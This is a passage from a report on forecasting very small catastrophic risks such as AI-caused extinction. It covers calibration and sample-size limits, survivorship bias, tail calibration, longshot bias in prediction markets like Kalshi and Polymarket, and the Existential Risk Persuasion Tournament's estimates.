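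Their numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and chance differences between the sets of questions far outweigh the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule. Of these, only the 1,000 or so with true probabilities below 1% would matter. Gross overestimates are even easier to detect. If a forecaster says 1% for events whose true probability is one in a million, 300 questions without an event provide 20-to-1 evidence against her estimate. But it is hard to find 300 independent questions that resemble the catastrophe.

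### Shared causes

Questions whose outcomes share a common cause provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions. Suppose an evaluator asks whether each of 450 banks will fail this year. If banks fail only in a general crisis, and then all fail together, the 450 questions are effectively one. A year without failures then gives a likelihood ratio of 1.009, but an evaluator who assumed independence would calculate 59 and badly overrate the evidence.

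For weaker links, statisticians use an effective sample size,

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the average correlation between pairs of outcomes. This is the number of independent questions that would measure the frequency of events equally precisely. With a correlation of 0.01, 4,500 questions are worth 98, and no number of further questions can bring the total above 100. A correlation that small is easy to overlook. For two events with a 0.1% chance each, it means that if one happens, the chance of the other rises to about 1.1%. A major war could do at least that to hundreds of forecasting questions at once. Spreading the questions over many years helps only to the extent that the causes change from year to year.

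### Records that only survivors can read

Human extinction adds another difficulty, because nobody would be left to resolve the question. Every extinction question that anyone scores will have resolved "no", whatever the risk was. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, point out that even if cosmic catastrophes were very frequent, observers should expect to find themselves on a planet that had not yet been destroyed.

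Researchers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use reasoning similar to the rule of three. *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, which would have been less than 10% likely if the annual extinction risk were above 1 in 87,000. They then correct for survivorship by assuming that early humans had to pass a further step, such as language or science, before anyone could study the record. If that step comes by chance at a constant rate, the correction changes the bound by less than a factor of two, however low the rate, because in a very dangerous world the few species that reached the step would have reached it quickly, so their histories would be short.

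The correction is severe only if the step takes a fixed time close to 200,000 years. Every species able to ask the question would then have survived about that long, so we could learn almost nothing about the risk from its survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a fixed time implausible. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) rejects the broader claim that unobservable extinctions bias estimates drawn from the historical record.

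This reassurance covers only hazards that early humans also faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer no similar bound for man-made risks such as nuclear or biological warfare, and AI is newer than either. A catastrophe that killed 10% of the world's population would still leave billions of people to score the forecasts, so for events of that size, having too few trials is a much bigger obstacle than having too few survivors.

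### Passing the usual test and failing in the tail

An AI forecaster can be well calibrated on thousands of ordinary questions and still be unreliable about extremes. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) show in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* how this can happen with forecasts of quantities such as rainfall. The usual test records, for each outcome, the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below it. If the forecasts are calibrated, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of them fall below 0.1 and half fall below 0.5.

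In one of their mathematical examples, restated here in terms of a river, a forecaster passes this test perfectly but misjudges the probability of a rare event. Suppose the river's yearly peak is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 meter above a mark on a bridge. Each year the forecaster tosses a coin. On heads, she announces that the peak is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 meter below the mark to 1 meter above it. On tails, she announces that it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2 meters above the mark. She passes the test because her errors in the two directions cancel. But the river rises more than 0.99 meters above the mark in 1% of years, and her forecasts give that event a probability of 0.5% on heads and 50.5% on tails, or 25.5% on average.

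Allen and colleagues therefore examine the tail separately. They first compare how often outcomes exceeded a high threshold *t* with how often the forecasts implied they would:

occurrence ratio = (number of outcomes above *t*) / Σ(1 − *F*ᵢ(*t*)),

where *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that forecast *i* gave to outcomes up to *t*. They then repeat the usual test on the outcomes above the threshold alone, to see whether the forecasts were right about how extreme the extremes would be. A tail-calibrated forecaster has a ratio close to 1 and passes the repeated test as the threshold rises. The river forecaster's ratio at 0.99 meters is 0.04.

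The same failure occurs in real weather forecasts. Allen and colleagues examined 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. After a standard statistical correction, the forecasts looked reliable on the usual test. But above 5 millimeters, roughly the wettest 3% of cases, they gave too little probability to heavy rain, and the error grew at 10 and 15 millimeters. Tests at the two higher thresholds overwhelmingly rejected tail calibration. These tests somewhat overstate the evidence because they treated the cases as independent, although one storm can bring rain to many stations.

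More sophisticated models do not remove the problem. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) found it in forecasts of British wind speeds from both simple formulas and neural networks. Penalizing tail errors during training made the forecasts of extreme winds more reliable but made the forecasts as a whole worse. Average scores don't help find such errors either, because Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved that, for any proper scoring rule, some forecast with the wrong tail has an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

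For yes-or-no questions, the occurrence ratio is calculated by taking all events given less than a 1% chance and dividing the number that happened by the sum of their stated probabilities. The rainfall data suited this kind of check because even the wettest 0.5% included about 400 cases. Forecasts of rare disasters give much smaller totals. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster's probabilities add up to 3, between one and six events will happen about 92% of the time.

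### When the argument behind a number is wrong

Some very small probabilities come from a scientific calculation instead of a track record. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the probability a reader needs is

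P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose a report calculates a one in a billion risk of catastrophe. A reader thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the argument is flawed and a 0.1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure. For a calculated risk of 10%, the same correction would make no practical difference.

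A 0.1% estimate for the chance of a serious flaw is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The flaw can be in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers understood the physics but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

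Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. One analysis put the risk that a collider at Brookhaven would create a planet-destroying form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere, far more than the calculated risk. The collider had already run for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the analysis had ignored the survivorship problem. Their corrected bound was one in a trillion, so the flaw had not made the original bound too low.

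The risk if the argument fails matters most and is also the hardest to estimate. A flaw could mean that the risk is lower than calculated, but Ord and colleagues point out that when the calculated figure is almost zero, practically every alternative is higher. If the argument fails, the reader is left with whatever she would have believed without it, and for a physics experiment that may already be a very small number. Independent arguments also reduce the problem, because a catastrophe could happen only if all of them failed. A later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider combined arguments in this way for black holes. The first was that they would decay. If they were stable instead, and the ones that cosmic rays make had done no harm, those from the collider could be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which current physics suggests they could not do. If they could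 lose it, either they would grow too slowly to matter or similar ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

Modest doubts about an estimate like AIRO's 0.01% can change its order of magnitude. If a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the reasoning behind it is unsound, and would put the risk at 1% in that case, her overall estimate is about 0.11%. A forecaster may already have allowed for such doubts, but she had to guess how much to allow because, as Narayanan and Kapoor observe, no model can estimate the probability that the model itself is wrong.

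### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to disregard estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that a forecaster can justify a number to a skeptic by pointing to similar past events, a reliable theory or her own track record. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links size to frequency. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither a comparable set of past events nor such a theory. A good record on other subjects isn't enough either, because nobody would believe an excellent election forecaster who announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year.

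They add that the estimates differ too widely to be useful. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. These critics also suspect that the published figures are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study or forecast its risks. Their political argument is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could accept, and that a forecaster's hunch does not provide one.

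This objection is compatible with giving probabilities to one-off events in general. Scott Alexander defends that practice in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him. His main argument is that the alternative is vaguer language. For example, "very unlikely" describes both humans' chance of reaching Pluto by 2050 and their chance of reaching the Andromeda galaxy, though the second is far smaller. His evidence for trusting such numbers is that skilled forecasters are well calibrated on questions with probabilities like 17% or 20%, which provides little support for estimates like 0.01%.

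There is a similar dispute about the research on superforecasters. In 2022, Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, and his coauthors called the research program a "masquerade", accusing it of using sports-like tournaments to assess extreme risks that require the mathematics of extreme values. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments were never meant to assess such risks. They served American intelligence agencies, and the organizers chose questions whose answers they expected to have a probability between 10% and 90%.

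In that defense, Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how rare events must be before the benefits disappear. No one had tested whether superforecasting teams could handle extreme risks. They also relay the critics' point that it might take centuries to find out who is well calibrated in the tails, and that even then the answer would rest on a single run of history.

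Tetlock and colleagues reply that Taleb's side needs probabilities too. Taleb and his coauthors want strong precautions against systemic risks but admit that some risk claims are frivolous. Anyone who separates frivolous claims from serious ones is judging how likely they are, even without writing down a number. Without that judgment, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Tetlock and colleagues also distinguish forecasters' skill from the decision about when to sound an alarm. In their illustration, superforecasters who catch half of the real threats raise a false alarm in 16% of harmless cases, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. To catch 99% of the threats, even superforecasters would have to accept false alarms in 90% of harmless cases. The choice between these policies depends on values,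 but greater skill means fewer false alarms under either one.

The same reply applies to Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose restrictions on AI development partly because they expect restrictions to increase existential risk. Their argument compares two probabilities, and that comparison has no better track record than the estimates they reject. They place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. But a published estimate of 0.01% could just as easily be used to justify doing nothing, and the outcomes so far support it no better than they support 0.1%.

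The reply shows that policymakers cannot avoid probabilities, but it does not show that the published ones are accurate. How accurate they need to be depends on the decision. The $800 billion safeguard passes the test of $10 million per life only if the annual risk exceeds 0.02%. For a government choosing between estimates of 0.01% and 0.1%, the decision would depend on a difference that no existing record can confirm. A safeguard with the same effect that cost $8 billion would pass the test at any annual risk above 0.0002%, so the government could buy it without deciding which forecaster is right. Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies like this, which make sense across a wide range of estimates.

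## Market evidence: why prices overstate unlikely events

Prediction markets have settled hundreds of thousands of contracts that traders bought for less than 10 cents on the dollar, so researchers can check how often the events happened. On several exchanges, they happened less often than the prices implied. This pattern is called the favorite-longshot bias, in which prices overstate the chances of unlikely outcomes, or longshots, and understate those of favorites. Richard Griffith described it in 1949 using the odds on American horse races, and economists have since found it in many other betting markets. If an exchange listed a contract on an AI-caused catastrophe, its price could be far too high to serve as an independent check on AIRO's 0.01%.

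### Three hundred thousand prices from Kalshi

Kalshi, which opened in 2021, was the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States. Besides the usual Yes contract on an event, it offers a No contract that pays $1 if the event does not happen. The two together cost $1, so when one trader pays 5 cents for Yes, another pays 95 cents for No.

In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) analyzed trades up to April 2025 in 46,282 Yes contracts on 12,403 events, from the Oscars to inflation figures. They kept contracts that stayed open for at least a day and attracted at least $1,000. For each, they took the last price before closing and, where available, prices at 24-hour intervals up to ten days earlier. Counting both sides of each trade gave 313,972 prices, a third of them at 10 cents or less.

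Buyers who paid 10 cents or less for a contract lost more than 60% of their money on average. Losses shrank as prices rose, and contracts above 50 cents earned small profits. The same pricing error causes a larger percentage loss on a cheap contract. For example, a 5-cent contract that pays out 2% of the time loses 60% on average, while a 95-cent contract on the opposite outcome, which pays out 98% of the time, gains about 3%.

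For Yes contracts, Bürgi and colleagues fitted a straight line to the profit before fees, in cents:

profit = −1.74 + 0.034 × price.

A buyer at 5 cents loses about 1.6 cents on average. At 1 cent, the fitted line predicts a loss of 1.7 cents, which is more than the buyer paid, so the line can't be used to correct prices near zero. Prices were biased on each of the last ten days before closing. Heavy trading reduced the bias only a little, since the slope was 0.032 in the most-traded fifth of contracts and 0.045 in the least-traded fifth.

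Kalshi's records also show which trader set each price by posting an offer (the "maker") and which accepted it (the "taker"). After fees, which only takers paid at the time, makers lost an average of 9.64% per purchase and takers lost 31.46%. Both groups did worst on cheap contracts, but makers bought fewer of them. Makers gained 2.6% on contracts priced at 50 cents or more.

To explain these returns, Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which traders disagree about an event's probability and the most confident become takers. If the true probability is *q*, the traders' average belief is

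*q* + *β*(0.5 − *q*),

so a positive *β* pulls beliefs toward 50%. Disagreement alone (*β* = 0) did not fit the data, because makers would then have earned their best returns on cheap contracts. The best-fitting versions had a *β* between 0.06 and 0.12.

The researchers call this bias modest, which is true for ordinary events. With a *β* of 0.09, traders on average give a 15% event an 18% chance. But for a 0.1% event, the same formula gives an average belief of 4.6%, and a third of the model's traders would assign the event a negative probability. The model is suitable for prices of a few cents or more, but not for very rare catastrophes.

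### Where the bias weakens or reverses

The bias depends on the subject and on how far away the outcome is. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, a larger exchange that runs on a blockchain. Le compared the odds implied by prices with the odds at which events happened:

ln(true odds) = *a* + *b* × ln(odds implied by the price).

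If *a* is zero, a slope *b* above 1 means prices are too close to 50%, as in the favorite-longshot bias, and a slope below 1 means they are too far from 50%.

On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before closing and 1.32 more than a month before closing. In that earlier period, it was 1.73 for politics and 1.74 for sports, but 0.96 for entertainment. If *a* is zero, a slope of 1.73 means that a 5-cent price corresponds to a true chance of about 0.6%. Weather contracts showed the opposite pattern in the last two days, with slopes between 0.69 and 0.97. At 0.69, a 5-cent price would mean a chance of nearly 12%. Le's main analysis leaves out prices below 5 cents. About half of the variation between slopes was noise.

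*Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) found a similar reversal in contracts on daily maximum temperatures. Longshots were overpriced mainly far in advance. In the last 1 to 12 hours, the main error was overpriced favorites, and it was nearly ten times as large. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites earlier research that also found a reversal, with underpriced longshots in some baseball and hockey betting. Berg and Rietz (2019) found no bias on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange for election forecasts.

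In the largest study of Polymarket, the average return on low-priced contracts depended heavily on the method of averaging. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examined 588 million trades made between November 2022 and March 2026. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3% when every dollar counted equally, though the 95% confidence interval ran from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. They lost 6.3% when every contract counted equally, but gained 4.1% when related contracts, such as those on all the candidates in one election, were combined and each event counted once.

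| Subject on Polymarket | Return below 10 cents, contracts weighted equally | Return below 10 cents, dollars weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | −16% | −46% |
| Crypto | −15% | −13% |
| Finance | −3% | −72% |
| Culture | −26% | −19% |
| Technology | −21% | −19% |
| Weather | −25% | +25% |
| Sports | +2% | +18% |

The prices of these purchases are closer than Kalshi's to the probabilities that matter for catastrophes. Buyers paid 1.17 cents per contract on average, and about 0.94% of the contracts paid out. That suggests prices were about a quarter too high, but the margin of error includes no bias. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe looked only at purchases below 5 cents and weighted contracts equally, the loss was 0.5%, which is also indistinguishable from zero. The evidence for a strong bias is therefore much better at 5 or 10 cents than at 1 cent.

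A single correction for all prices would be convenient. Yang (2026), in *Are Prediction Market Prices Probabilities?*, proposes one and fits it to 290,730 contracts and questions on six platforms:

*p* = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*q*) + *λ*).

Here *p* is the price, *q* is the true probability and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. The formula converts the true probability into a position on the curve, shifts that position by a constant *λ* and converts the result into a price. With Yang's pooled estimate of 0.183 for *λ*, a contract on an event with a 10% probability costs almost 14 cents.

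Kalshi supplied 93% of the data, and estimates of *λ* vary widely between platforms. The estimate is 0.164 for Polymarket and 0.187 for Kalshi. On Manifold, where people bet play money, it is −0.218, which means prices there were too low. Yang interprets *λ* as including a premium for financial risk, but such a premium cannot explain the higher estimates on three sites where forecasters compete only for reputation: 0.287 on Metaculus, 0.570 on Good Judgment and 0.635 on INFER, which had just 90 questions.

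The distortion shrinks over time, from about 0.17 when a market opens to half that within the first third of the contract's life and near zero by the end. Yang also finds almost no distortion in markets with more than $10,000 of trading. This conflicts with the Kalshi study, which found the bias in its most-traded contracts, and with Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, who found the largest longshot losses where the most money had already been traded.

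Even taken at face value, a *λ* of 0.183 would raise the price of a contract on a 0.1% event to only about 0.18 cents. A price of 2 cents would require a *λ* above 1, more than five times the estimate. If contracts on very rare events trade at 2 cents, something else must also be raising the price.

### Competing explanations

One long-standing explanation, which the Kalshi model supports, is that bettors overestimate the probability of unlikely outcomes. But Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe point out that a general human error should also appear in sports, which make up the largest share of Polymarket's contracts, and it does not appear there.

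Another possibility is that bettors judge the odds correctly but enjoy a small chance of a large win, as lottery players do. *Do Prediction Markets Match Option Prices?* (2026) compares Polymarket contracts on the price of Bitcoin with financial options on the same outcomes, and finds a price gap consistent with speculative demand for unlikely outcomes. Some Polymarket users do buy longshots habitually. The 10% of accounts that had most favored longshots in the past made 26.6% of the next month's purchases below 10 cents. But they lost 22% on those purchases, while everyone else lost 20%, so a distinct group of thrill-seekers does not account for the losses.

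Prices can also differ from the average belief even when no trader is biased. Charles Manski showed in 2006 that if traders stake all their money on the side they prefer, a price of *p* is compatible with any average belief between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². At a price of 2 cents, the average belief could be anywhere from 0.04% to nearly 4%.

Fees lower the return on longshots but don't change how likely they are to pay out. Kalshi charged takers 7% of *p*(1 − *p*) on a contract priced at *p* dollars, which added almost 7% to the cost of a 2-cent contract and 3.5% to the cost of a 50-cent one. But the bias appears before fees are counted, and on Polymarket it appears in markets without fees.

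Minimum price steps matter more as events get rarer. In the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi contracts traded only at whole cents from 1 to 99, so a contract on an event with a 0.01% chance could not trade for less than 100 times its expected payout. Polymarket allows steps of a tenth of a cent on some contracts, which is still ten times too coarse for AIRO's estimate.

### Why nobody corrects a 2-cent price

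The price of an unlikely event can stay too high because a trader would earn less by betting against it than from a safe investment. Suppose a contract trades at 2 cents, the event has a true probability of 0.1%, and the market has four years to run. The price is 20 times the true probability. A trader who knows this can buy No for 98 cents. No pays $1 with a probability of 99.9%, so the expected gain is 1.9 cents, or 1.9% over four years. The same 98 cents in a safe investment at 4% a year would earn 16.6 cents, or 17%.

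If the exchange pays no interest, selling beats the safe investment only when the Yes price exceeds 14.6 cents. Any lower price can persist even if every trader knows the true probability. On Polymarket, the No side of "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" traded at about 96 cents for months. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, use this example to argue that prices are discounted probabilities:

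price of a contract = probability that it pays × discount for waiting.

Traders required an average return of 3% to 7% a year to lock up their money, according to estimates from contracts that stayed above 90 cents for at least a week and did not later collapse. Contracts priced at 90 cents or more were underpriced, and more so the longer they had to run. Correcting for the required return removed between 48% and 88% of that increase in underpricing. Some of the contracts used for the estimates still had slightly uncertain outcomes, so the estimated returns may be too high.

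Locked capital cannot explain the Kalshi results, because ten days' interest on 98 cents is only a tenth of a cent. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also tested whether longshot losses were smaller where Polymarket lets traders use the same collateral for several outcomes. Losses there were slightly larger, though the comparison involved different events. Locked capital mostly affects contracts that have months or years to run, as a contract on a global catastrophe probably would.

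Exchanges have responded by paying interest on open positions. As of December 2026, Kalshi pays 3.50% a year, down from 4.05% when the scheme began, to eligible American customers with an average balance of at least $250. The rate can change at any time. As of March 2026, Polymarket paid a variable rate of 4.00% on positions in selected markets. The table applies these rates to the seller in the example, assuming that the rates stay the same for four years and that she reinvests the interest.

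| Interest on the position | Seller's expected return over four years | Yes price above which selling beats 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 14.6 cents |
| 3.5% | 16.7% | 2.3 cents |
| 4% | 18.9% | 0.1 cents |

At Kalshi's rate, the seller still earns slightly less than the 17% from the safe investment, so the 2-cent price can persist. At 4%, she has a reason to sell until the price is right, if she trusts the exchange to still be operating in four years. Long-dated prices are therefore sensitive to the terms of the account. Lowering the interest rate by half a percentage point raises the highest price that can persist from 0.1 to 2.3 cents, a larger difference than that between AIRO's 0.01% and a rival's 0.1%.

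Lower collateral would have a similar effect. *Kalshi to allow trading on borrowed funds* (Hoffman, 2026) reported a plan for margin trading on some contracts. *Kalshi Asks the CFTC to Let Institutions Trade Event Contracts on Margin* (Tupikova, 2026) described a request to let a few large traders post less than full collateral. A seller who had to post only 10 cents would expect to earn 19% on it over four years. But she would owe the other 88 cents if the event happened, and the exchange might be unable to collect it after a catastrophe.

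### Whether AI traders reduce the bias

AI forecasters that recognize overpriced longshots could sell them and push prices down. Trading records don't show directly whether this happens, because Kalshi's data don't identify traders, and Polymarket's data identify accounts but don't show whether a person or a program controls them.

The indirect evidence shows no clear effect of language models on the overpricing of unlikely events. On Kalshi, the slope of profit against price fell from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021 in the first four months of 2025, but it was already as low as 0.023 in 2022, when language models can hardly have mattered. On Polymarket, longshot buyers kept losing money in data up to March 2026. The most experienced fifth of accounts, which probably includes many automated ones, still lost about 22% on purchases below 10 cents. An AI forecaster that copies market prices would reproduce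 the bias.

Better forecasts would remove only some of the obstacles to correcting the bias. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that traders may not have known about it, and AI could help with that. They also mention small markets and risk. Half of the Kalshi contracts attracted less than about $9,000 in total, and makers gained an average of 2.6% on contracts at 50 cents or more, with a standard deviation of 33%. An AI trader also gives up the same 17% when it locks money away for four years.

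### What is different about a catastrophe

A market price would carry almost no information about the risk of human extinction. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI causes human extinction within four years. A buyer of Yes could never collect and could only hope to resell to someone more worried. A buyer of No would receive $1 in every future in which anyone can use money, so to him the contract is a four-year savings bond, whatever the risk of extinction. If he could earn 4% a year elsewhere, he would pay up to 85.5 cents for it. Any Yes price up to 14.5 cents could therefore persist, because he would have no reason to trade. The interest Kalshi pays would lower that limit to 2.2 cents. Both limits depend on interest rates and would be the same whether the risk was 10% or one in a million.

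Most people would survive a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, but the winner of a bet on it might be dead or the exchange bankrupt. Polymarket also needs a working internet, someone to propose the outcome, and a vote if others dispute it. It has paid winners in a digital token designed to stay at one dollar, which might fail in such an event. The payout may also buy very little, because shops and supply chains might have failed. Suppose a buyer thinks the catastrophe has a 1% chance, expects to be able to collect in half of those cases, and expects a dollar to buy a fifth of what it buys today. A contract that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens is then worth 0.1 cents to her. Read as a probability, that price is 0.1%, a tenth of her estimate.

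A different effect pushes the price up. If money keeps its value after a catastrophe, survivors who have lost their income will need it more, so people may pay more than the expected payout for protection. Sellers will also ask for more, because they would have to pay just when their other investments had collapsed.

Catastrophe bonds show how this premium works for smaller disasters. To pass on the risk of a hurricane, an insurer borrows from investors, keeps their money in safe assets and pays them extra interest. If a storm meets the conditions in the contract, the investors lose some or all of their money. Suppose the chance of a total loss is 1% a year. The expected loss is then 1% of the investment, but investors will want more extra interest than that for accepting the risk, perhaps 3%. Anyone who read the extra interest as a probability would overstate the risk threefold.

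Yang's formula comes from this field. Shaun Wang developed it in 2000 to price catastrophe risk. With a fixed *λ*, the relative markup grows as events get rarer. When *λ* is 0.183, the price is 1.6 times the true probability for a 1% event and 2 times for a 0.01% event.

Investors in catastrophe bonds can separate the premium from the probability because specialists independently estimate the expected loss from storm records and models of damage to buildings. A hurricane leaves the currency, the courts and most investors unharmed, so the contract can pay as written. An AI-caused catastrophe has no comparable loss model and might destroy the means of payment. If a contract on such a catastrophe traded at 2 cents, a trader could not tell how much of the price came from the probability, the premium or the cost of waiting.

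## Tournaments and surveys: how people estimate small risks

Asking people for a probability avoids the waiting costs and risk premiums that distort market prices. But for very small risks, whom researchers ask and how they word the question can each change the estimate by orders of magnitude.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known attempt to collect such estimates is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the forecasts of its 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war. Karger told 80,000 Hours that his team spent about six months on definitions and wrote three pages on what counts as an existential catastrophe caused by AI. A catastrophe meant the death of more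 than 10% of humanity within five years, and any fall in the world's population below 5,000 counted as extinction.

Participants first made their forecasts alone, then revised them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage the organizers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their numbers in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

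The institute set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts for 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. For later dates, it rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. The main figures for 2050 and 2100 are the participants' own beliefs, for which they earned nothing. The table gives the medians, as Rose Hadshar and the institute summarized them.

| Risk | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
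|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Nuclear extinction | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Natural extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |

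The superforecasters' 0.01% for an AI catastrophe comes to about 0.001% a year if spread evenly over the eight years to the end of 2030, and the AI experts' 0.35% comes to about 0.04% a year. AIRO's 0.01% a year lies between them. The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, compared with 9% and 1% for the median superforecaster.

Both groups put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural hazards such as asteroids at about 0.004%. Karger concludes that the experts did not simply exaggerate every small probability. For extinction caused by AI, which has no base rate, the two groups' estimates differed by a factor of eight.

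The experts were volunteers, so their median may not represent their fields. According to readers who quoted the full report while discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people work on AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Despite their different probabilities, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organizers asked them to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks.

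### What four months of debate changed

In their first private forecasts, the superforecasters gave a 0.5% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the AI experts gave 6%. By the end, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. The gap had roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with twelve times at the start. Karger puts little weight even on this change, because the usual significance test treats the forecasts as independent, and participants had been talking to each other and reading the same news about AI.

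Some of the debate was poor. Karger recalled that some experts based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and that superforecasters replied that this was one philosopher's opinion. Participants later complained about slow comment threads and teammates they knew only as anonymous usernames. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger thinks this did little harm to the final figures, because the people who stayed hardly changed their minds.

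*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because an outcome that could embarrass them was decades away. In a second project, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether better discussion would help by bringing together 22 people who disagreed about AI. Karger estimates that they spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.12%. Both groups looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds. They expected the answer to the best question to narrow their initial gap of roughly 25 percentage points by only about one point.

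The two sides were much closer on the distant future. Over the next 1,000 years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the skeptics 30%. Besides extinction, that category included the loss of half the population together with a large fall in well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether the danger would arrive this century.

### Percentages and odds

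The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their median estimates for 2100 were 5% for human extinction and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both fell between the median estimates of the superforecasters and the experts.

The researchers then asked members of the same sample again, after showing them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents answered by filling in X in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, respectively 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the first answers.

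The second survey changed both the response scale and the examples, so its results cannot show which change affected the answers. One likely cause is anchoring, people's tendency to give estimates closer to numbers they have just seen. When the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several respondents picked the lowest one left. They may have meant only that AI extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list.

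Percentages may also anchor estimates. A participant in the forum discussion argued that people usually see percentages between 5% and 95% and see long odds in lotteries, so the two formats suggest different ranges. As an example of how high a "low" percentage can be, Karger cited Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told *New York Times* journalists that she was an optimist about AI extinction and put the probability at about 15%.

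Neither of the public's estimates deserves much trust. The estimate of 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes is about 650 times lower than the superforecasters' estimate for natural hazards alone. To separate the effect of the odds format from that of the rare examples, another forum participant proposed showing one group the lightning example as 0.0003% and asking another group for odds after showing it examples no rarer than 1 in 100. When Karger described the survey in September 2024, his team had not yet tried the odds format on superforecasters or experts. An institute employee expected the effect to be smaller for them, because the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

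### Ignoring small chances and inflating them

Most people ignore near-zero chances until they are asked about them, and then overweight them. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Morris (2023) calls this the "Heisenberg effect" of forecasting, because asking for the estimate changes it.

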